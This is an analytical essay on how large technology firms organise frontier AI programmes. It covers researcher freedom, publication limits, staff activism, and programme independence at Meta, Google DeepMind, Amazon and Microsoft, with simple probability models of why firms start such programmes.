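At FAIR, the research laboratory that Yann LeCun founded in 2013, Meta also gave researchers wide freedom to choose problems and publish. A small group there trained the first Llama model, which Meta released in February 2023, so researchers with this freedom can start a serious language-model effort. Meta assigned later Llama models to a separate product group.

LeCun had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He wanted to build world models, which learn from video and other data how the physical world behaves. He stayed at Meta while it let him pursue this. In 2025 Meta put Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work, made LeCun report to him, and cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR. The Information reported that LeCun was also unhappy about a new layer of review for FAIR's papers.

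He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to build world models at his own company. A few weeks later, he told the Financial Times that Wang had no experience of how research works and that nobody should tell a researcher like him what to do. He also said that the people Meta had hired for its new laboratory were completely committed to language models.

LeCun was promoting a new company by then, so he had a reason to criticise his old one. But his complaint is consistent with the timing of his departure, since he left when he lost influence over the choice of problems rather than when he first disagreed with Meta's approach. His departure did not obviously harm the programme. The superintelligence laboratory, staffed by people who wanted to work on language models, released its first model about five months later.

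### Limits on publication

Modern Descartes suggests three reasons why Google used to publish so freely. Papers brought prestige, researchers could take their knowledge to another employer anyway, and progress in the whole field helped Google because few other companies could offer AI to a billion people. OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft weakened the third reason, since a rival could now use Google's ideas on the same scale.

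The large laboratories have since become more secretive:

- In February 2023 Dean told Google's researchers that they would share papers only after the work had gone into products, according to The Washington Post.
- OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published a month later, left out the model's size, its training data and the compute behind it.
- In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back important papers on generative AI for six months, and that staff found it harder to get approval for work that might help competitors or make Gemini look bad.

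DeepSeek, which still publishes its methods in detail, is the main exception among developers near the frontier.

The research on pay suggests that these limits should drive away some of the best people. The effect on each firm has probably been smaller, because all the large American laboratories tightened their rules at about the same time. Someone who wants to publish freely and also train frontier models now has few places to go, so no single firm has to pay researchers much extra to accept the limits. That would change if one leading laboratory let its researchers publish freely again.

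### Objecting and refusing

The scarcity of AI researchers probably also gives them some power over what their employers do. Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge University, argued this in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a review of six years of campaigns. He credited the campaigns' successes to a shared culture and to strong bargaining power, which researchers had because AI talent was in high demand and short supply. He expected this power to weaken if the supply grew or the culture broke up.

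The best-known successful staff protest took place at Google in 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Press reports said that about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

The largest staff revolt in the industry protected a frontier programme. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman was back within five days. Many employees were about to sell shares at a high price, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty.

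Staff have also changed the rules on objecting. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition within days. Since January 2026 a California law has protected some employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers, which gives them a little freedom that their employers cannot withdraw.

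The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, addressed the speed of frontier AI development, a much broader issue than one military contract. But people who sign a letter can keep training models, and a letter lacks the force of a threat by nearly all of a company's staff to resign. Microsoft and Google both continued their programmes.

There is no public case of staff stopping a large firm from starting a frontier AGI programme. Staff have changed contracts, release plans and employment terms, and have sometimes left to start new programmes. Dario Amodei and several colleagues, for example, left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic.

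Researchers can't easily stop a firm from starting a programme by refusing to join, because the firm needs only about 30 of the roughly 3,000 people with frontier experience. If 90% refused on principle, the firm could still approach the other 300. Staff have more power once a programme exists, because the firm would struggle to replace its core researchers all at once.

Some researchers' refusals may have kept a programme from starting without anyone outside the firm noticing. A chief executive who asks senior researchers about starting a programme and learns that none of them would join it has no reason to make the conversation public.

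## The programme's independence from the rest of the firm

A large firm that has hired a frontier team still has to decide where to put it. Inside a product division, managers can keep interrupting the team with urgent requests. Far away from the rest of the firm, the team may struggle to get the parent's chips and data. Programme independence is the latitude of the whole programme from the parent firm's product demands, pay rules, budgets and approvals, and a programme can have more of it in one respect than in another:

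| Part | More independent | Less independent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The head answers to the chief executive or owner | The head answers to a division with its own profit targets |
| Budget and compute | The firm sets aside money and chips for several years | The programme competes for chips with paying customers |
| Pay | The programme has its own grades and salaries | The firm's usual scale applies |
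| Release | The programme decides when to launch a model | Product, legal and publicity staff can each refuse |
| Product duties | Few or none | The programme has to supply and maintain products |

A parent company can usually take any of these back, because a division has no contract with its parent. It can also add them later, as Microsoft did in March 2026 when it put another executive in charge of its Copilot assistant so that Mustafa Suleyman could concentrate on models.

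A programme's independence from the rest of the firm is different from its researchers' freedom to choose their work. A chief executive may keep product managers away from a programme so that its head can direct every researcher towards one model. Google Brain was closer to the reverse. Its researchers chose their own problems, but executives decided whether the public could use the results.

### The case for separate units

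Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, made the best-known argument for separation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). His main evidence came from computer disk drives. Each new, smaller type of drive held less data at first, so the established makers' best customers did not want it, and it sold only in small, less profitable markets. Managers sensibly gave their engineers and money to the drives those customers wanted. Two thirds of the established makers of 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch model, and the others were about two years late.

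Christensen concluded that a firm would keep giving such a product too few resources while it had to compete with the main business for them, and that the firm should therefore give it to a separate unit, small enough for small sales to matter. Quantum, which made 8-inch drives, did roughly this in 1984. It financed some employees who wanted to build a smaller drive for personal computers, and kept 80% of their company. When its older business declined, Quantum bought the rest and put the new company's managers in charge. By 1994 Quantum shipped more drives than any other maker.

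Christensen's wider theory has not held up well. King and Baatartogtokh (2015) asked experts about 77 examples from his books and found that only seven clearly fitted all four of the theory's main elements. They did not test his advice to set up separate units, but that advice depends on his account of why established firms fail.

Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman, also professors of management, accept that new work needs its own unit but argue that the unit must stay tied to the parent at the top. In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004) they compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation:

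| How the firm organised the work | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Within its ordinary departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Through a team drawn from several departments | 9 | None |
| In a team outside the usual structure, with little support from managers | 4 | None |
| In a separate unit, with senior managers linking it to the parent | 15 | Over 90% |

One of their cases was *USA Today*, whose website had separate staff on another floor. The newspaper's managers had little reason to help them, and the site ran short of resources. In 2000 the publisher kept the web staff separate but brought the site's new head into the senior team and tied executives' bonuses to shared targets.

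These results are probably too clear-cut, because O'Reilly and Tushman classified the attempts themselves, presumably knowing how each had turned out, and only four attempts had separation without support. But a later survey of firms by Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern. Separate units helped mainly where senior managers worked closely together and formal links joined the units.

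Christensen's advice fits frontier AI poorly. His units start small and cheap, but a frontier programme needs many chips from the beginning, and usually only the parent can supply them. Existing customers also want AI, particularly the businesses that rent computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google's search advertising is the main exception, because AI answers could displace it.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a programme inside the firm can use K chips but loses a fraction d of its effort to product requests, while a separate programme gets only k chips and no requests. Separation is better when

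k > (1 − d) × K

If a programme has 20,000 chips inside the firm (K), would have 8,000 outside it (k), and loses 30% of its effort to product requests (d), it has the equivalent of 14,000 chips for its own work and should stay inside. Product requests would have to take more than 60% of its effort before separation gave it more computing power for that work. The calculation understates the harm from interruptions that break up long projects, but it shows how much a programme can lose by moving away from its parent's data centres.

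### DeepMind's attempt to stay separate

Separation makes most sense for a newly bought company that has not yet launched a product. Puranam, Singh and Zollo (2006) found that, in technology acquisitions, merging the acquired firm into the buyer's structure made new products less likely if the firm had not launched any before.

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, DeepMind had no major product and its founders wanted to build AGI. They sold on the conditions that DeepMind would stay in London, Google would not put its technology to military use, and an ethics board would oversee the work. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that a legal agreement gave this board control over any AGI that DeepMind produced. Neither company has published the agreement. Press accounts describe only one meeting of the board, which Elon Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015. He helped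 found OpenAI later that year.

DeepMind's leaders spent several years trying to turn the promises into a stronger legal structure. Suleyman, a co-founder, describes the plan in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). DeepMind would have become a "global interest company" with independent trustees, and Google would have kept funding it and using its technology.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off talks with DeepMind about giving it more independence the month before. DeepMind's leaders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google was paying for the research and wanted more commercial use of it. After the talks failed, a council of mostly Google executives was to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

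DeepMind had little to bargain with. Its accounts show that in 2019 it lost £477 million on revenue of £266 million, all from other Alphabet companies, and that Google cancelled £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders could have left and taken some colleagues with them, but they would have needed somebody else to pay for the chips.

DeepMind had a lot of independence in practice. It spent years on the board game Go and on predicting the shapes of proteins, neither of which was an obvious way for Google to make money. Its product work was light, and included improving computer speech and reducing the energy used to cool Google's data centres. But Google could still take work away from it. In 2018 Google took over DeepMind's health team, although DeepMind had assured the public that it handled patients' data separately from its parent.

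Google also duplicated some work. DeepMind published Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021, while Google Brain was preparing the even larger PaLM. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he had written a one-page memo in which he called it stupid to split the company's people and computing power among separate efforts.

### What the merger changed

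After the 2023 merger with Brain, Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, led the combined group and reported to Sundar Pichai. Until that year, Alphabet had counted DeepMind's costs under "Other Bets", along with ventures such as self-driving cars. It moved DeepMind's costs to its central costs because DeepMind was now working with the whole company.

The merged group quickly took on more product work. It had to build Gemini, the model that would run in Google's products. In October 2024 the team behind the Gemini app joined the group, so a laboratory that had mostly avoided products for a decade became responsible for Google's competitor to ChatGPT.

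DeepMind's founders lost the argument about who should control AGI, but they gained control of most of Google's AI research and had a much stronger claim on its chips. This is close to the arrangement O'Reilly and Tushman recommend, because the group kept its own leader, who ranked near the top of the firm.

Google's models improved after the merger, but the threat from ChatGPT would have made Google spend more on them anyway. The case is better evidence that DeepMind didn't need to keep its distance from products to compete in language models. It had done that for nine years without getting Google to the front, and it was near the front within about a year of taking on product work.

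### Meta's TBD Lab

From the start, Meta tried to protect its programme from product work. In August 2025 Alexandr Wang divided Meta Superintelligence Labs into four groups. One of them, TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), trains the main models, while the other three handle long-term research, products and infrastructure. Press reports described a closed area near Mark Zuckerberg's desk that other employees could not enter. The October 2025 job cuts in Meta's AI groups did not affect TBD Lab.

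Disputes arose despite this protection. In December 2025 The New York Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that Wang had disagreed with Chris Cox, the head of products, and Andrew Bosworth, the technology chief. Cox and Bosworth wanted the new model to learn from Facebook and Instagram data to improve the apps' feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. The newspaper also reported pressure to cut $2 billion from the budget for headsets and smart glasses so that Wang's team could have more money.

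Cox and Bosworth had a reasonable case, since advertising pays for the laboratory and Zuckerberg told shareholders that better advertising was one reason for spending on AI. But a model trained mainly to rank posts would probably not have brought Meta closer to general intelligence.

Wang is independent of other executives but not of Zuckerberg. The Financial Times reported in the same month that Wang had told associates he found Zuckerberg's close supervision suffocating. TBD Lab is therefore unlikely to give researchers more freedom to choose their own problems than a product team would.

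The arrangement lasted long enough for the laboratory to release its first model in April 2026. Whether it lasts longer depends mostly on Zuckerberg, who once gave his virtual-worlds project similar protection but was later willing to scale it back.

### Amazon's AGI organisation

Amazon gave its programme some of the same protections, but got much less from them at first. Most of the inside account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Business Insider, as relayed by Mint.

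In 2023 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, pushed for the company to compete in frontier research. Amazon quickly set up six research groups in a new Artificial General Intelligence organisation. Rohit Prasad, a longtime executive on the Alexa voice assistant, ran it and reported to Jassy. The organisation had its own job levels and pay so that it could compete for AI staff. In its reporting line and pay, it was about as independent as a unit inside Amazon could be.

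Prasad's organisation tried to build many kinds of model at once. Its first technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), covers three models of different sizes that write text, along with Canvas, which makes images, and Reel, which makes video. In December 2025 Amazon announced four more models and two services, one for building customised versions of Nova and one for making agents that use a web browser.

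Spreading compute this way makes each model weaker. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a developer with more compute should increase a language model's size and its training data by about the same proportion. Because pre-training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data, a team with a sixth of the compute should train a model about 40% as large on about 40% as much data. This is only an illustration, since Amazon's six groups did not necessarily get equal shares and image models need less compute than the largest language models.

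Nova was nevertheless improving. *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a preview of Nova 2 Pro scored 62 on a general index of ten tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The earlier Nova Premier scored 32, and the leader at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 73.

### The move to one model

Prasad left in December 2025. The following month Amazon put the AGI organisation under Peter DeSantis, a senior vice-president who also ran the company's chip and quantum-computing work. DeSantis moved engineers and compute from the many Nova models to a few large efforts, and in practice to one, Frontier Model Research. The group began as a long-term research project within the AGI organisation. Pieter Abbeel, who had joined Amazon from the robotics start-up Covariant, took charge of the group after Prasad left.

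In July 2026 Amazon laid off staff in its AGI organisation and closed AGI Lab, which it had formed in 2024 around the people it hired from Adept. David Luan, the lab's leader, had already left in February. Mint reports that the cuts surprised many employees, because frontier research jobs had been among the most prized in the company.

Amazon also stopped developing Nova Premier, Nova Omni, Canvas and Reel, although existing customers could keep using them. It kept some smaller Nova models and the customisation and agent services. In *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, Constantin (2026) called the changes a retreat. That fairly described the closed laboratory and the cancelled products, but Amazon was also committing most of its AI computing budget to a new model.

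The reorganisation probably reduced the programme's independence. Prasad had reported directly to the chief executive, while Abbeel's group reported to a manager who was also responsible for selling Amazon's chips. In return, the group got a larger share of the compute and had fewer products to support.

### How Ergo scored

Amazon introduced the new model at its re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026. It dropped the Nova brand, named the model Ergo and released it with open weights. Ergo handles only text and has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at a time. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) reported that Amazon's head of AI, Matt Wood, called Ergo the first product of a model "production line" that Amazon had begun building about 11 months earlier. That was around the time DeSantis took over.

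Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and 12 other models. This selection includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Higher is better, and Amazon ran all these tests itself except where the table says otherwise:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
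| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 (independent) | 58.3 | 13.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 83.3 |

The full results are less flattering than Amazon's summary. Ergo had the best open-weight score on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones, and Kimi won the other eight. On GDPval-AA, Ergo came sixth of the eight open-weight models. Amazon argues that its private tests are the most objective because it kept their data out of training. But Amazon built the model and also chose the tasks, which come from its own businesses.

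Outside measurements also put Ergo behind the best models. International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* reports Artificial Analysis scores of 38 for Ergo and 46.6 for Kimi. Nova's 62 came from an older version of the index, so it is not comparable with these scores. Ergo ranked fourth among open models and 32nd overall on the Agent Arena Index, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026), though that outlet's reliability is uncertain.

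In his conference speech, DeSantis acknowledged that Ergo was close to the latest closed models but "not quite as good", and said it was ahead of the best from a few months earlier (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). But on long tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about three times as high as Ergo. Still, Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on all 12 tests Amazon published, and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 of them.

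These results strengthen Amazon's claim that it trains its own models near the frontier. But Amazon has not released Ergo's training data or code, so outsiders cannot check how much Ergo learned from other developers' models. The programme's aim is also less clear than it was in 2023. *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (News, 2026) still describes DeSantis as the head of an artificial general intelligence unit, but Amazon presents Ergo as a cheap, fast tool for programming and office work.

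### Independence, focus or people

Amazon's AGI organisation had its own pay scale and direct access to the chief executive, so too little independence does not easily explain its slow start. The programme produced Ergo after it had moved closer to the chip business.

The wide range of Nova models may still reflect the programme's lack of independence. Amazon wanted a product in every category, which makes sense for a cloud company with a catalogue to fill. A programme free of product demands could have refused to build a video generator. It is not publicly known whether Prasad chose to build such a wide range or had to because of Amazon's sales needs.

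A shortage of people probably mattered too, since Amazon's recruiters were complaining about pay, location and reputation in late 2024. Amazon may have lacked a few experienced leaders, but it does not seem to have lacked staff in general, because it finished Ergo in a year when it lost Luan and laid off other AGI staff.

Too little focus is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Amazon dropped most of its image, video and multimedia work, concentrated on one text model and had it ready in about 11 months. DeSantis said something similar at the conference, where he explained that Amazon "did go quiet" because it needed time to retool, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). He would naturally prefer that account to one in which Amazon had fallen behind. The group also received more compute at the same time, so it is impossible to separate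 the effects of focus and extra compute.

Google builds text, image and video models and stays near the frontier, so a firm can sometimes work on many kinds of model without falling behind. Amazon seems to have attempted more than its people and chips could support.

### Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon can also be patient because it owns parts of two leading developers. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by 2025, and in February 2026 it agreed to put up to $50 billion into OpenAI, most of it subject to conditions. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* reports that Amazon's investments in the two could exceed $100 billion. That sum would pay for almost six years of a programme at $17 billion a year, the generous estimate used earlier.

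The comparison makes the investments look more expensive than they are. Amazon can sell its shares later, and both developers buy computing from it, whereas it could not recover the money spent on a failed training run. The investments also give Amazon's customers access to the developers' models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were far ahead of Ergo on most of the harder tests.

Amazon is running its own programme while still working with other AI developers. Fried reports that it will keep offering Anthropic's models, and according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026), it expanded its partnership with OpenAI at the conference where it launched Ergo. Amazon can earn money from computing whichever model a customer picks.

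This arrangement protects Abbeel's group from pressure to make a profit quickly, but it also makes the group easier to close, because no important part of Amazon depends on it. A cheap open-weight model takes some business from Anthropic and OpenAI and gives Amazon more bargaining power with both. A model good enough to replace theirs would cost far more to build and take sales from companies whose profits Amazon shares.

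## How talent and freedom feed back into the decision to start

Amazon started its AGI programme and then had trouble hiring for it. Another firm's leaders might expect the same trouble and never start. Outsiders would then see a firm that chose not to build AGI, even though a shortage of people led to that choice.

### The chain as a calculation

The chance that a firm ends up with a working programme is

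P(start) × P(team, given a start) × P(enough freedom, given a start and a team)

This covers both kinds of freedom, the researchers' and the programme's. It leaves out money, the legal right to do the work and persistence when early models disappoint. Suppose leaders choose to start with probability 0.5, a capable team then forms with probability 0.4, and that team gets enough freedom with probability 0.5. These figures, and the changes to them below, are invented:

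| | Leaders start | Team forms | Enough freedom | Working programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Talent becomes easier to hire | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Leaders notice and become likelier to start | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.195 |

An analyst who ignored the leaders' reaction would expect better hiring conditions to add 5 percentage points. They add 9.5, almost twice as much.

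Promising a programme more independence can help it attract a team but make leaders less likely to start it. The promise might raise the chance of enough freedom to 0.7 and the chance of a team to 0.5. With a 0.5 chance of starting, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175. But some leaders will not pay for a programme they can't direct. If the promise cuts the chance that they start to 0.3, the chance of all three is 0.105, almost the same as before the promise.

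### Why separate estimates mislead

Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated for the firms that got through the earlier links. People often multiply estimates for large firms in general instead.

Suppose half of all large firms are attractive to researchers, with plenty of chips and convinced leaders, and half are not:

| | Leaders start | Team forms | Enough freedom | Working programme |
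|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive firms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.504 |
| Unattractive firms | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.253 |

Multiplying the averages of the first three columns gives 0.10, but the true average is 0.253. Nine in ten of the firms that start are attractive, so the average chance of forming a team is 0.64 among firms that start, compared with 0.4 among all firms.

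Multiplying the averages can also give too high a figure, because firms that are behind may have the strongest reason to start and the least to offer recruits. If half the firms had a 0.9 chance of starting and a 0.1 chance of forming a team, and the other half had chances of 0.1 and 0.7, then 8% of firms would start and form a team. Multiplying the averages would give 20%.

The chain also allows each firm only one attempt, but Meta, Google and Amazon all reorganised and tried again. A firm with a 10% chance of success each year would have a 41% chance of succeeding within five years if the years were independent. They are not fully independent, because whatever put recruits off one year often remains the next.

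### Microsoft's changing reasons

Most of the direct evidence about why leaders started programmes or declined to comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 case documents that Musk's side had selected to support his claims.

In August 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for a huge amount of computing to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Satya Nadella that the cost made it a "non-starter". In January 2018, when OpenAI wanted a larger deal, Harry Shum, then head of Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable chips. Nobody in the published emails proposed that Microsoft build AGI itself, because the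 executives did not yet think it was close enough to pay for.

By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind, and told Nadella and Bill Gates that Microsoft's core deep-learning teams were very small. Nadella testified that Gates still wanted Microsoft "to just do our own", but Nadella and Scott chose OpenAI.

This is the best documented case of leaders deciding against an in-house programme partly because they had no team ready for it. Nadella, however, testified that he and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was the most promising research direction, which might have led even a firm with a strong team to back OpenAI. But in his email at the time, Scott dwelt on what Microsoft's own people could not yet do.

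### The weekend Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI

In November 2023 a whole frontier team became available to hire. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them on Monday morning. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later confirmed that the company had put the cost of taking on OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion, including the value of shares the employees had not yet received. That is around $32 million for each of about 770 employees.

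Microsoft had invested a total of about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Nadella was now ready to spend nearly twice that on its people. His beliefs about AGI can hardly have changed over a weekend, but OpenAI's people might now leave.

His motive was largely defensive. He testified that hiring them was not his preferred outcome, but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. Courthouse News reported that he wanted to stop Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from founding a new company or working for Google or xAI. Microsoft's contract still barred it from pursuing AGI alone, and it is unclear how the new subsidiary would have dealt with that restriction.

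The offer also gave the team more bargaining power. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that it "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats to leave together, according to California Insider. Recruits usually hold back when they doubt that their colleagues will join them. Researchers who might have had that doubt now had one employer ready to take everybody. Altman then returned to OpenAI, so Microsoft never had to decide what the subsidiary would build.

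### The Inflection team

Four months later Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff. If it did so because a good team had become available, this would be a clear case of talent causing a firm to start a programme. The Competition and Markets Authority redacted Microsoft's stated reasons from its published decision. It wrote that Microsoft's internal documents supported those reasons only "to an extent" and that some indicated further motives, which it also redacted.

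The parts that the regulator published suggest that Microsoft mainly wanted Inflection's staff. Microsoft said that it already had Copilot, so it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Inflection's users, and that buying the whole company would have brought no material benefit. It knew Inflection well because it had invested in the company and given it a line of credit. Inflection was struggling to attract customers, which may be why its staff were willing to move.

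Mustafa Suleyman, who came with that team, later told the Financial Times that his personal mission was to build superintelligence at Microsoft, according to The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*. Nadella was publicly mocking other companies' AGI claims as late as February 2025, so Microsoft may have acquired its stated aim along with its team. Nadella may instead have hired Suleyman because he already wanted a programme, which he preferred not to announce while the contract forbade one.

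### When people want independence

Musk's attempt to bring OpenAI into Tesla may be a case of a programme that never started because the team would not accept the owner's terms. According to a timeline OpenAI published, Musk demanded a majority of the shares and absolute control of a planned for-profit company in 2017, and the other founders refused. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla. He resigned from OpenAI's board the next month.

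California Insider quotes a text message from around 2018 in which Elon Musk said he planned to recruit "three or four people" from OpenAI to Tesla and expected more to follow. Tesla did not become a developer of general-purpose language models. Musk started xAI in March 2023.

OpenAI is a party to the dispute and chose what to include in its timeline. Tesla was also short of cash in 2018, so it might not have started a programme even if the founders had agreed. But the sequence of events fits a leader who wanted a programme and could not get the team, because the team valued its independence more than his money.

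Other firms have granted researchers independence in order to recruit them. Google accepted DeepMind's conditions in 2014. Yann LeCun has said in interviews that he joined Facebook in 2013 on condition that he could stay in New York, keep his university post and publish the laboratory's research. These promises helped both companies acquire research groups that later mattered to their programmes, although neither company was then planning a frontier AGI programme in the present sense. Both companies later took back much of what they had promised, so researchers who want similar terms today have good reason to ask for them in writing.

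Meta seems to have decided to start its 2025 programme before it recruited the team. Mark Zuckerberg had named general intelligence as the goal in January 2024, and he approached many researchers and start-ups after Llama 4 disappointed. If one group had refused, he would probably have tried another. A leader this determined responds less to the supply of talent than Nadella did, so the feedback probably matters most in firms whose leaders are undecided.

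### Which link failed first

The table compares the main firms. "Choice" means the leaders' decision to start.

| Firm | What held or failed first | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017–18 | Choice failed, because executives doubted that AGI was near | Fairly sure: private emails, but selected for a lawsuit |
| Microsoft, 2019 | Choice failed, partly because its own teams were behind | Fairly sure: private email, partly redacted |
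| Microsoft, since 2024 | The team held first, before the legal right and the stated aim | Sure of the order, unsure of the reasons |
| Apple | Choice failed, because leaders limited spending | Moderately sure: unnamed sources |
| Amazon | Choice held, then hiring or focus failed | Unsure which of the two |
| Meta | Choice held, then the first team's models fell behind | Moderately sure: the new laboratory followed soon after |
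| Google | Choice and team held, but researchers' freedom scattered the compute | Moderately sure: mostly former staff |
| Alibaba | Choice held, and no later failure is visible | Unsure: company statements |
| ByteDance | Choice held, and no later failure is visible | Unsure: company statements and Chinese press |
| DeepSeek | Choice held, with chips bought before the team formed | Fairly sure: founder's interviews and technical reports |

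Microsoft has three rows because its answer changed over time. Other firms might need as many if their private emails became public. The entries for Alibaba and ByteDance are the weakest, because neither company has had to disclose how it made its decision and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a programme had met its leaders' expectations.

### What the comparison misses

Ten rows about eight firms are too few to separate several causes, particularly when the firms watch one another and their decisions are not independent. For example, Microsoft backed OpenAI because of Google, and Google reorganised because of OpenAI.

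The larger problem is that firms can ask researchers privately before they announce anything. Suppose 20 firms each ask whether a good team would join them. Eight learn that one would and start programmes, while the other 12 are turned down and never announce anything. An outsider sees eight starters, all with teams, and concludes that trouble hiring never stops a firm from starting, although it stopped 12 of the 20. The outsider would also assume that the leaders of those 12 firms were not interested.

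Apple could be a firm whose leaders sounded out a frontier team and gave up. No reporting suggests they did, but Apple is secretive enough that it could have gone unreported. This possibility weakens the earlier argument that talent can't be the main constraint because most firms that tried have succeeded.

Accounts written after the outcome also make decisions look neater than they were. Confino (2024) describes the 2019 emails about OpenAI as the exchange that would "ultimately kick-start" Microsoft's AI investment. But Microsoft had already agreed to give OpenAI $50 million worth of computing in 2016, then refused to give more in 2017 and hesitated in 2018. Shum's email about seeing no breakthrough looks like a misjudgement only because OpenAI succeeded, and would look prudent if OpenAI had run out of money in 2020.

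### Whether a new programme adds research

When a large firm starts a programme, it may increase the total amount of frontier research or just move people from one employer to another. Suppose a researcher produces 10 units of useful work a year at an established laboratory. A new programme has worse tools at first, so the same person produces only 6 there. The effect on the whole field depends on how well the old laboratory replaces them:

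| Output the old laboratory recovers | Its remaining loss | New programme's gain | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| 2 of 10 | 8 | 6 | –2 |

Hiring an engineer whose former colleagues can take over their work should therefore increase total research, while hiring a rare research lead may reduce it for a year or two.

Established laboratories seem to recover fairly well from losing senior staff. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reported in spring 2026 that only two of OpenAI's 11 co-founders remained, and that people leaving were going to Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and start-ups. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra that September. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI lost little, because nobody can observe what it would have built if those people had all stayed.

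Some moves between firms clearly add nothing overall at first. In April 2024 Musk said he was raising pay for Tesla's engineers because OpenAI kept trying to recruit them (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk says he's increasing salaries for Tesla engineers*). Musk was also moving Tesla staff to his own start-ups. According to press reports, one engineer, Ethan Knight, went from Tesla to xAI, then to Meta, and within weeks to OpenAI. Each move may have helped the employer he joined, but three of the four employers were working on much the same problem.

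A firm may even gain from hiring people it cannot use well if a rival would otherwise hire them. Nadella's testimony about the weekend in 2023 fits this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that players in 43 simulated AI races always tried to accumulate researchers, compute and data. This finding rests on the organisers' recollections of role-playing games, so it is poor evidence about real firms.

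New programmes add more to the supply of people with frontier experience when they train newcomers. If a programme hires 30 of the roughly 3,000 people who already have that experience, the total does not change at first, but if it then trains 100 others, the total rises by about 3%. DeepSeek is the clearest example, since few of its young recruits would otherwise have worked at an American laboratory. Its published methods also helped developers elsewhere.

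Giving chips to a new programme likewise adds to frontier research if they would otherwise have served ordinary cloud customers, but not if another laboratory would have rented them. Microsoft, which trains its own models and also sells computing to OpenAI, could have to choose which of the two gets its chips. In the long run, more demand should lead manufacturers to make more chips, but in any one year the firms are largely bidding for the same supply.

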